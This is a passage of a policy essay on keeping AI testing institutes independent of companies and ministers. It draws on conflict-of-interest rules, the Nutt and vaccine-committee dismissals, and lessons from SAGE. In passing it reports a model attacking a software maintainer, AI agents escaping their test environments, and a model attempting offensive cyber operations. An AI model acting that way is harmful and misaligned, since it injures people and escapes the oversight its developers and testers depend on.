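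An inquiry into one disaster doesn't show how many regulators had similar habits and no accident. But the finding resembles the 737 MAX case, where the regulator also knew too little to challenge the company. A unit could therefore have strict rules on shares and jobs and still repeat a company's views because nobody on its staff knows enough to dispute them.

### The case for hiring from the labs

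Refusing to hire anyone from an AI company would remove some conflicts of interest but probably make this last problem worse. People who have worked at a lab know which tests it runs, which ones it tends to skip, and what vague wording in a safety document might conceal. AISI advertises this experience. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. On its recruitment page, AISI also tells applicants they can work with leading AI companies.

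The case against such closeness is also strong. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to demand anything from companies, and The Star reports that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. AISI says its partnerships give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies outline their methods but withhold the details. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and it has announced a deeper research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests.

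Dependence on voluntary access could change a unit's behaviour without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose, for illustration, that each harsh report carries a 10% risk that the company stops sharing its models. Softening one report may look sensible to the director, because it avoids a small risk of losing something very valuable. But the same reasoning applies to every harsh report, and a unit that publishes six has a 47% chance of losing access at some point. If the director softens each one for this reason, after a few years the unit no longer writes harsh reports.

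AISI's record so far does not look like capture. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. These findings are slightly weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because a company can fix a gap before release and take some credit. Reports of alarming capabilities, such as taking over a hardened network, can even help a company by showing how capable its model is.

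AISI's published findings on Mythos 5's attacks on a software maintainer are better evidence. They embarrassed Anthropic, which still let AISI test its next model before release. This is only one case, but it suggests that offending a company may have milder consequences than a nervous director would assume.

On balance, a unit should hire from the labs and manage the resulting conflicts of interest, because otherwise it would depend on the same companies for explanations.

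### Conflict rules at the three units

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has published detailed terms for AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, who also led the original taskforce. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he held shares in four companies within the taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in three, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, at a price calculated as of June 2023, when he took the job, so that he would not benefit from later events. He arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI.

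Hogarth also had to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and could not share inside information with his other businesses. He kept his job at the investment firm Plural but agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope. A stricter government might have required him to leave Plural, but it might then have had to find another chair.

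Matt Clifford, a member of AISI's advisory board, sold his shares in the AI company Faculty, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024).

The people who run the tests probably matter more than the chair, and general rules for public employees apply to them:

- **AISI:** British civil servants have to declare conflicts of interest. The government can also delay or put conditions on jobs that they take in the two years after they leave.
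- **CAISSI:** US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. This includes matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating a job. Officials can grant waivers, as they did for Sacks.
- **EU AI Office:** EU staff may not handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution about any new job, and it can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

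General conflict-of-interest rules can miss problems particular to AI. An expert told Wei and colleagues that conflict reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know the AI industry or the different jobs in it. An ethics officer might ask about shares but not about a promise of future shares, free computing power, or a partner who works at a lab. A testing unit should write its own rules on these points and publish them for all technical staff, in about as much detail as Britain gives for Hogarth. Private evaluators have begun to do this. For example, Apollo Research describes its conflict policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

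### What the safeguards cost

Selling shares can cost an employee a fortune. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake from the start of 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, or somewhat less if the company had issued new shares. Hogarth called his sale "expensive". The rule is still worth having, because someone with that much at stake could hardly judge the company fairly. Where a private company won't let former employees sell, the unit could have them give up any gain, as in the Stability AI arrangement.

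Recusal, or staying out of decisions about a particular company, deprives the unit of some of its best knowledge. If three of eight cyber testers used to work at OpenAI, full recusal removes more than a third of the team from work on OpenAI's models, and probably the people who know those models best. A reasonable compromise is to let them suggest attacks and explain how the company works, but not grade the results or write the conclusions. These limits could last for two years after they leave the company. Waivers should be rare, public and approved by somebody outside the unit.

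Cooling-off periods make people wait before joining a company they have tested. The wait makes recruitment harder, especially when jobs last only a couple of years. Someone who works for two years and then waits six months without pay has in effect taken a 20% pay cut.

The unit could pay people during their cooling-off period. At AISI's top salary, this would cost £72,500 per person before pension contributions and tax. If 25 people a year left for companies they had tested, the total would be about £1.8 million, or just under 3% of AISI's annual funding, which seems affordable. But the patent study suggests that officials may also be lenient towards firms that never hire them. A cooling-off period does little to prevent this, so staff should have to report job talks with a company as soon as the talks begin and stop working on its models.

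If the unit hires from rival labs, a former OpenAI researcher can check a former Anthropic researcher's work. This adds little expense, but the two may well agree about rules for the whole industry, just as committee members with shares in two AI companies would. The unit also needs people from universities, intelligence agencies and the organisations that attackers target. They will take longer to learn how frontier models work, and some will find the lab veterans intimidating.

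Computing power is a less obvious source of dependence. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out much of the world's supply, and they also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do. Public supercomputers avoid this dependence, but they are expensive and don't give the unit access to closed models. They are most useful for testing downloadable models and for developing new tests without revealing them to any company.

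Publication rights are easiest to win before a test starts, when neither side knows whom the results will favor. The agreement could commit the unit to publishing its main findings within 30 days of the model's release, unless a named official outside the unit approves a delay for security reasons. Some companies might share less under those terms or push for a narrower test, but a unit that needs permission to publish each finding will eventually stop asking to publish the awkward ones.

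A second team can repeat some of the tests. Although the computing is often cheap, the staff time is expensive, and a team from another country would need its own access to the model. It's cheaper for the second team to read the first team's records and write its own conclusion without seeing the original one. Doing this for one report in ten, chosen at random after the unit has finished writing, would probably catch a habit of softening conclusions, but it would miss any test the unit had decided not to run.

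Governments have no good way to stop their staff from coming to share AI companies' outlook. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures against this were largely hopeless. Hiring people with different backgrounds helps a bit, and so does giving one person who can take criticism the job of arguing against each report before it goes out.

### Signs that an outsider can look for

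Journalists, legislators and academics can't read a unit's private files, but they can compare how it treats different companies. If a unit describes the same weakness as "serious" in a downloadable Chinese model and "an area for improvement" in a model from a company that gives it early access, somebody should ask why. They can also check whether the unit ever publicly disagrees with a company's own safety document. A few dozen reports without any disagreement would be odd, though agreement alone isn't suspicious, because a company that knows an outside test is coming has good reason to be accurate.

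A unit's choice of questions can also suggest capture. For example, AISI's results supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had defined "Critical" itself. A unit that only checks companies against their own thresholds lets them decide what counts as dangerous. It should set its own thresholds and publish them before it tests a model.

Gaps in access are another sign of capture, but only if outsiders can see them. The unit could publish a list of every major model, with the date it received the model, which version it got and what the company refused to provide. Without such a list, outsiders have to rely on news reports, as they did for some of the models that AISI missed in September. The unit could also publish how many of its staff leave each year for companies they have tested. A high number may only mean that the unit hires good people. A clearer sign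 of capture would be if its reports on a company became gentler shortly before staff moved there.

An agency's decision to stop publishing is harder to interpret as a sign of capture. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Low funding and White House control seem the more likely reasons, though company pressure could have played a part. Whatever the reason, outsiders can no longer judge CAISI's work, which would suit a company that had captured it.

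The most useful sign of capture is probably the direction of a unit's mistakes. An honest unit should sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient, and if both were equally likely, at least nine of ten mistakes would favour companies only about 1% of the time. But lenient mistakes are easier to discover, because criminals or academics eventually find the flaws a unit missed, while nobody notices that a reported danger never existed. A fairer test is to compare the unit with another country's institute that examined the same models. If both missed the same flaws, the tests were probably too weak. If one unit keeps missing flaws only in the models of the companies it works with most closely, outsiders have good reason to suspect capture.

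## Protecting technical advice from political pressure

A unit that resists influence from companies still works for ministers, who choose its head, set its budget and decide what it may publish. A minister who dislikes a finding can dispute it, but that takes evidence other scientists can check, and it is usually easier to weaken the unit that produced it.

### How to weaken advice without disputing it

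A minister who dismisses one adviser also warns the others, and so may not need to dismiss another. Stopping publication of the advice attracts less attention. The experts keep their jobs and the minister still gets their advice, but outsiders can no longer see when a decision goes against it.

A government can also cut an advisory body's funding and call it a saving, as Congress did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. It can change the body's remit so that staff who used to look for dangers work on trade instead. Or it can ask the same question of someone else who is likely to give a more welcome answer.

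These steps are usually legal, and they can all have innocent explanations, such as an adviser's poor performance or a need to cut spending. A useful test is whether the minister's stated reason would have led to the same decision if the advice had been welcome.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on the harm drugs cause. The home secretary must consult it before moving a drug between classes A, B and C, which set the maximum penalties, but doesn't have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, but the government moved it to B. In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy from A to B, and the government refused.

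The council's chair was David Nutt, who studies how drugs affect the brain. Early in 2009 he published an article estimating that horse riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, rebuked him, and he apologised to anyone he had offended. In October a research centre in London published a lecture in which he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October.

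Johnson said that Nutt could not be a government adviser and also "a campaigner against government policy". He didn't argue that the ranking was wrong. John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, publicly agreed that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco, and he kept his job. That suggests Johnson objected more to the campaigning than to the science, although he probably wouldn't have dismissed a chair who campaigned for his policy.

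Two members of the council resigned within days, and three more on 10 November after a meeting with Johnson. Another two left in spring 2010, while the government was hurrying to ban the stimulant mephedrone. One of them was the council's veterinary expert. The law required the council to have one, so her resignation briefly put the legality of the ban in doubt. In 2011 Parliament removed the requirement for particular kinds of expertise.

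The dispute also led the government to publish its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. The main ones are:

- Advisers should be free from political interference. They may discuss their advice in public even when it contradicts policy, subject to normal confidentiality.
- Advisers should respect the government's right to weigh other things besides science, and make clear in what capacity they are speaking.
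- The government should publish the advice unless it has an overriding reason not to, such as national security.
- Ministers should explain their decisions publicly, especially those that go against the advice, and should normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting what it says.
- Neither side should act to undermine mutual trust.

Scientists disliked the last principle because a minister could treat almost any criticism as a breach of trust. But the principles seem to have helped. The government went against the council's advice when it banned khat, a mild plant stimulant, in 2014 and the possession of nitrous oxide for recreational use in 2023. Both times, ministers gave their reasons and did not dismiss the chair.

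Some of the pressure may have moved to appointments. Alex Stevens, a criminologist, resigned from the council in 2019 in protest at what he called political vetting of candidates. The principles, which Britain wrote after its best-known dismissal of a scientific adviser, also leave out civil servants, who have their own code. AISI's staff are civil servants, so the principles don't protect the people there who test frontier AI.

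### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Federal law links the committee's recommendations to insurance cover and to a programme that provides free vaccines for about half of American children.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that he was dismissing all 17 members. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public trust. He added that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028.

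The charge about conflicts of interest was weak by then. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Even if all those conflicts were serious, they would have justified removing only one or two people.

Kennedy appointed new members within days, and the committee soon changed its advice:

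- In June 2025 it recommended against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that most American flu vaccines no longer used.
- In September it advised giving children under four a separate chickenpox vaccine instead of one combined with measles, mumps and rubella. It also made Covid-19 vaccination a matter of individual choice.
- In December it stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for all babies. Parents whose baby's mother tests negative were to decide with a doctor.

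In January 2026, the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating every child. It did not ask its vaccine advisory committee to vote on the change, even though Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had chosen the committee's members himself.

On 16 March a federal judge in Boston provisionally blocked 13 of the appointments, along with the new committee's votes and the January changes. The law protected the advice, but only nine months after the dismissals. An AI unit could not wait that long, because by then anyone could probably download a model comparable to the one in question.

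Other bodies reacted faster. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and several states stopped relying on the CDC's. Parents could still get independent expert advice, but they had to decide which of two official-looking schedules to believe.

### CAISSI's leadership and publications in 2026

The administration has not dismissed CAISI's staff, and the centre has kept testing models. But it has had trouble keeping a director and has published less about American models than one would expect.

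The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns in April to run the centre. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says Burns started on a Monday and was forced out by the White House that Thursday. The Daily Signal reported instead that the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". Both accounts could be right if Burns had begun work before the paperwork was complete.

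The department thanked Burns and said it had decided to move in a different direction. According to the Post's sources, officials worried about Burns's link to Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice in advance. A recent job at a company that the centre tests is a fair reason for concern. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the post. The next candidate from a lab may hesitate to make similar sacrifices.

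In May the department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA in charge of a classified process to test models' cyber abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

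A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, says the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

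Complaints also came from the president's own party. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help companies and researchers, including those who need to know about security flaws in Chinese models.

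Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. It had still not named one by 8 November. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who became director of NIST on 30 June, is CAISSI's acting director. He has the scientific standing to defend its findings, but he must also run the rest of NIST.

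CAISI has published some research since it reportedly stopped, although ABC News was still reporting the halt in November. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after the reported halt, and an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. In July the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In late November the centre released draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves what a person can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

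No assessment listed since June is clearly of an American model. Assessments of American models were already unusual before the halt, since the last one listed seems to be the centre's joint testing with Britain in 2024. The halt may therefore have blocked reports that were in preparation, but it didn't end a regular series. Publishing mainly about foreign models still gives a misleading picture, because readers learn about weaknesses in Chinese systems but have to rely on the companies, or on AISI, to learn about those in American ones.

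Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August about reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in these models, which the administration's own AI Action Plan requires it to study. Khanna asked the department to explain the reported change by 1 September, along with the halt and the departures of Burns and Fall. He wrote that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, though reports described Fall's departure as a resignation.

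The evidence is mixed on whether the government would have done the same if the advice had been more welcome. Burns was replaced before producing any advice, so that decision looks like part of a quarrel with a company. Security is a plausible reason for the halt, but it doesn't explain why reports on Chinese models could continue.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to *Trump names four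 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has no legal powers and no budget.

The Force's members still have considerable powers in their own jobs. Ferguson, for instance, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation may well be justified, but a company or evaluator might now be more careful about what it tells the Force.

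The Force's stated job doesn't include testing models or supervising CAISSI. If three of CAISSI's senior officials move to the White House as planned, they will answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, neither of whom helps lead the Force. But Trump also made Clayton his AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal efforts to keep the US ahead in AI. CAISSI's findings could reach the president through the Commerce Department, through Kratsios and Cairncross, or through Clayton. Having several routes is safer than having one if CAISSI's staff can choose any of them, but if every finding has to go through each office in turn, any office can hold it up.

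A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions, according to Reuters. The argument is reasonable, since the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Moving testers into the White House could help them compete with officials like Bessent, but it would also make it easier for the president's staff to see awkward findings first and ask for changes.

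The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science council. The council can add a useful industry view, but if its report replaces CAISI's findings instead of drawing on them, the government will have bypassed its own testers.

### What ministers are entitled to do

Voters can remove a home secretary but not the chair of a drugs council. A minister who accepts that cannabis is less harmful than alcohol can still keep cannabis illegal, for instance because a ban might discourage teenagers from trying it. Similarly, a government can accept that a model is dangerous and still allow it because rivals will release something similar within months.

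Kennedy's point about 2028 has some merit, because members with long, overlapping terms can outlast the government that chose them, and a new government may reasonably want some say over who advises it. But the new administration could have added members or replaced people as their terms ended. Replacing everyone at once removes the people who know why the committee gave its earlier advice.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary too, especially for attack methods, but this rarely justifies hiding the conclusion. AISI published its Zero Energy results without giving instructions for repeating the attacks. The NSA could presumably release similar summaries of its classified tests. A few conclusions, such as which hospital systems are open to attack, should stay secret until somebody has fixed the problem.

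Experts can also present their own values as science. In 2010 Nutt and two colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* that scored drugs out of 100 for overall harm. Alcohol scored highest, at 72, ahead of heroin at 55, largely because of the harm that drinkers do to other people. Counting only harm to users would have put heroin above alcohol. Either choice is reasonable, but scientists have no special authority to decide between them. An AI unit faces the same problem if it calls a model "too dangerous to release". It would do better to report how much the model helps an attacker and let the minister decide how much is too much.

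### Which protections work

**A basis in law** helps less than its supporters tend to hope. The drugs council had a statute, and Johnson could still dismiss its chair. The vaccine committee's legal status mattered more, because it gave doctors' groups legal requirements they could enforce in court. Nobody has a similar claim over CAISI's reports, because no statute requires the centre to publish them. The bills before Congress would be most useful if they gave the centre specific duties, such as publishing assessments, as well as a name and a budget.

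**Fixed terms** protect an adviser only if the minister can't end them early. The vaccine committee's members had terms of up to four years, and Kennedy dismissed them anyway. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, has stronger protection. The finance minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the office's chair. The law also gives the office a right to government information and requires it to publish its forecasts. In return, the office is not allowed to analyse the effects of policies other than the government's own.

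An AI unit could work on much the same terms. Its director would have a secure job and a duty to publish, and would stay out of arguments about whether to ban a model. When a minister asks, the unit should still be able to estimate the effects of different options, because ministers need that more than they need another forecast. The director's job would be harder to protect in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2020 struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Courts might treat a testing centre with no power over companies differently, but it would be unwise to depend on that.

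**A duty to give reasons** costs almost nothing, and Britain's later drug decisions suggest that ministers can accept it. The reasons have to address the findings, however, because nobody can check an explanation like "We decided to move in a different direction." The duty should also cover dismissals, with the reasons going to a legislative committee that can question both the minister and the person dismissed.

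Publication by default is probably the best protection against quiet pressure, because the government must then act openly to withhold a finding. A unit that has agreed with companies to publish within 30 days, unless a named official approves a delay, could apply the same rule to ministers. Each delay should lapse after 90 days unless the official renews it, and legislators with security clearance would still see the full report. The unit should also publish how many models it has tested and how many reports it has withheld, separately for domestic and foreign models. If 12 American models had been tested and no reports published, readers could then ask why.

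The deadline has to apply to the unit as well. Otherwise a director who wants to avoid trouble can leave a report in draft for months without anyone having to sign anything.

**A second body that can report** is the protection that depends least on any one minister. When the American centre, CAISI, published little about American models, Britain's AISI could still publish its tests of them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable all list weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. British ministers would also find it hard to hide a serious flaw if CAISI or a university had found it too.

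This works only while the second body has access to the models. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to make AISI wait for new models, which shows that one government can weaken another's testers as well as its own. Allies should agree on access before they need it. Each country should also fund at least one university group that can test downloadable models without anyone's permission. No minister could tell such a group to stop publishing, though it would know less about the newest closed models.

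## Asking for advice, agreeing on it and explaining it

Scientific advice can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith, for example if officials ask a question that no expert can answer or a minister mistakes a warning for a prediction. SAGE, the UK's emergency advice group, is the best-documented example, because a public inquiry could demand its papers and question its participants. Hallett's second report from the inquiry, published in November 2025, follows SAGE's advice from the choice of experts to the press conferences.

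### How SAGE worked

SAGE has no permanent members. COBR, the committee that runs the government's response to emergencies, activates it, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser chairs it. According to the UK Government, SAGE gives a consensus view across disciplines on scientific matters only, and doesn't make decisions or set policy.

In the pandemic, expert participants debated the evidence while observers from government departments listened and reported back. Sub-groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M-O modelled the epidemic, SPI-B studied behaviour, and the Environmental Modelling Group studied how the virus spread in different settings. But Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said its links with the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". That was a serious gap, because the effect of a lockdown depends on how many people obey it. The same problem came back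 in the 2022 mpox outbreak.

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, about once a week, although its designers had short emergencies in mind. More than 350 scientists contributed. Angela McLean, the other co-chair of SPI-M-O, attended 89 of the 100 meetings held from her first onwards, according to her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

Most of these scientists still had university jobs. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the Environmental Modelling Group, said that some people in government seemed to forget this. Universities could claim money to cover participants' teaching, but Noakes said the money was worth far less than the time they gave. One modelling group's funding lasted 18 months at most, and the epidemic lasted more than two years. A government that plans an emergency group for AI should therefore decide in advance who will pay for a second year.

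### Choosing the experts

Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, who co-chaired SAGE, drew up the first list of participants with its secretariat. They chose people who had modelled epidemics or worked on earlier emergencies such as Ebola. This was quick, and most governments would probably do the same if a new virus were spreading. But Vallance acknowledged that this approach favoured scientists who were already "known".

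Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that this made its advice less robust. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) found that SAGE relied particularly on epidemic modellers at first, partly because real-world data was so scarce. Scotland's advisory group had no experts in ethics or health economics.

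Whitty warned that inviting every possible group would have made SAGE "impossibly large" and left less time for scientists to challenge each other. Hallett accepted this but recommended a register of willing experts, which the government would refresh through open calls for applications.

A register would be even more useful for AI, because the government could finish security checks before an emergency and look beyond people from the same few companies. It should record each person's clearance, financial ties and most recent hands-on work with frontier models.

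### Asking the question

In the first months of the pandemic, most of SAGE's commissions, or formal requests for advice, came from the Cabinet Office team that supports COBR. Some were too narrow. Vallance said that officials often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Other commissions were so broad or vague that the experts had to find out what officials wanted before starting.

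Departments also sent requests straight to the sub-groups, often with what Noakes called "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought a "central clearinghouse", where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests, would have helped early on. The government introduced something similar in summer 2020.

Scientists bypassed the formal route too. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College London, emailed a paper on measures against the virus directly to an adviser in Downing Street. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), its lead counsel said Ferguson had confirmed that he wouldn't have done this if he had been satisfied that SAGE was passing on his views properly. Such an email can get a warning to the right person, but it also gives its author more influence than colleagues who keep to the formal route have.

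The most damaging problem was probably that the government, when it commissioned advice, didn't clearly tell the experts what it was trying to achieve or which measures it had ruled out. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said SPI-M-O was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he didn't know whether they were politically acceptable. The scientists were guessing at what the politicians would accept, so the politicians lacked an analysis that might have changed their minds. The Commons committee similarly asked whether advisers had treated the shortage of tests as fixed when they could have pressed the government to end it.

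AI experts could easily make the same mistake. For example, they might leave out the option of switching off an AI service that hospitals already use, because they assume no minister would agree to it.

Sometimes the government didn't ask SAGE at all. In July 2020 it announced Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals, without consulting SAGE or Vallance. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which provides SAGE's secretariat, says that, if asked, they would have warned that more indoor contact between households raises the risk of infection. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis*, which draws on interviews with officials and scientists, says that the government consulted SAGE about students' return to university too late for its advice to be useful.

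Scotland's advisory group could raise topics without being asked, and did so eight times. An advisory group on AI needs the same right, because ministers can't ask about an AI capability they haven't heard of.

GO-Science's example of a good commission is from early 2021, when the government asked SAGE for the scientific basis of a plan to leave lockdown. By then the scientists understood what the government wanted to achieve and had much better data. They also knew it would take about five weeks after each step to see how infections responded, so the government could build that wait into its plan.

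### Agreeing on an answer

SAGE's main written output was its minutes, which took the form of a consensus statement. This approach followed the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response, recommended in 2010 that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

SPI-M-O could reach a consensus without compromising. Several teams estimated R, the average number of people each infected person infects. When one team's estimate stood out, the others questioned it, and sometimes found that it came from different data or assumptions. If the estimate was still different but scientifically sound, the group reflected the difference in its stated confidence. McLean told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she listened carefully at the main meetings to make sure the consensus statements matched the discussion.

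Medley estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by two days at most, and Hallett thought the delay was worthwhile. It would usually be worthwhile for AI too, because the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 1% in two days at the rate AISI has measured. The delay would matter much more during an attack.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M-O, objected that SAGE and its sub-groups put too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views. He argued that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards a particular one. He also said that minority views didn't always reach ministers. This matters most when the majority is wrong, because people who rely on the minutes won't know that some experts disagreed.

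Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but said ministers had two other ways to learn about disagreements. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and officials who observed SAGE heard the full debate. Neither was very reliable, because the briefings helped only the people who attended or saw a note of them, and Hallett found it unclear whether observers felt able to challenge the minutes.

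Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, gave a better defence. He said that a prime minister who heard several conflicting opinions would inevitably ask their two chief advisers which one to listen to, and would then be relying on one person's view instead of a view that many experts had tested. This is a good reason not to give a minister only separate opinions, but a consensus with two sentences on the main disagreement would avoid the problem.

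Boris Johnson, then prime minister, heard dissenting views even though SAGE's minutes left them out. In September 2020 he met several dissenting scientists, including Carl Heneghan of the University of Oxford, who kept in touch with him and his advisers until November. Most SAGE participants had no such access. If SAGE had recorded the main dissenting arguments, other experts could have answered them before Johnson heard them.

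Hallett concluded that, on balance, the consensus approach had worked, and that recording every difference of opinion would have taken too long. But she wanted future minutes to state the group's confidence, highlight uncertainties and explain their causes. She also suggested giving ministers a range of options and letting them choose.

SAGE stated its confidence only occasionally, and Whitty said it should have done so more thoroughly from the beginning. The labels it did use could be confusing. In minutes from September 2020 that GO-Science quotes as a good example, SAGE said it was "certain" that more infections would lead to more deaths, then added "high confidence". It isn't clear whether that leaves any room for doubt.

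It is better to state the probability and the quality of the evidence separately. We can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an estimate of a 50% chance that a new model's safeguards will fail within a month may be little more than a guess.

### Explaining the answer

Ministers often confused forecasts with scenarios. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many cases there will be next week. A scenario explores what would happen under stated assumptions, such as how many patients would need intensive care if new restrictions began next month. One common type, the reasonable worst-case scenario, describes the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures.

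In autumn 2020, modellers drafted reasonable worst-case scenarios, which the government publicly used to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers for their failed "predictions". But a scenario with no countermeasures is unlikely to come true once the government acts, so the outcome is weak evidence of the model's quality.

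This also makes scenarios hard to check, and a careless modeller could use that to avoid scrutiny. Advisers should therefore give ministers some short-term forecasts as well, so that everyone can see later whether the forecasts were right.

For AI, "a downloadable model will probably match this one within eight months" is a forecast, while "if criminals steal this model tomorrow, they could shut down hospitals by the weekend" is a scenario. A minister who repeats the claim about hospitals but leaves out the theft turns the scenario into a forecast.

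Vallance's private notes from 2020 describe more basic difficulties. In June he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and in July that Johnson struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times". These are one tired adviser's notes. Vallance didn't think Johnson was unusual, however, and Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

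Advice on AI depends heavily on both ideas. An adviser could replace "the length of tasks AI can do doubles every five months" with "if today's models can do a job that takes an expert a day, next year's may manage one that takes a working week". If a model triples an amateur's chance of making a dangerous pathogen, the minister needs to know whether the chance has risen from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 10% to 30%.

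To explain its models, SPI-M-O wrote introductory papers for ministers, lent two of its scientists part-time to the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, and often sent McLean to Taskforce meetings to answer questions. But misunderstandings persisted. Hallett recommended preparing a short training module that decision-makers could take at the start of an emergency. This might help a bit, though busy ministers will probably remember more from a regular adviser who keeps explaining the same few ideas.

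Ministers also blurred the line between advice and decisions by telling the public that they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase implied that scientists had made the decisions, and Hallett thought this might have contributed to the abuse some of them suffered. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. To protect experts from such abuse, an emergency group may want to publish how many of them dissented but withhold their names until the crisis is over.

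### What happened to the advice

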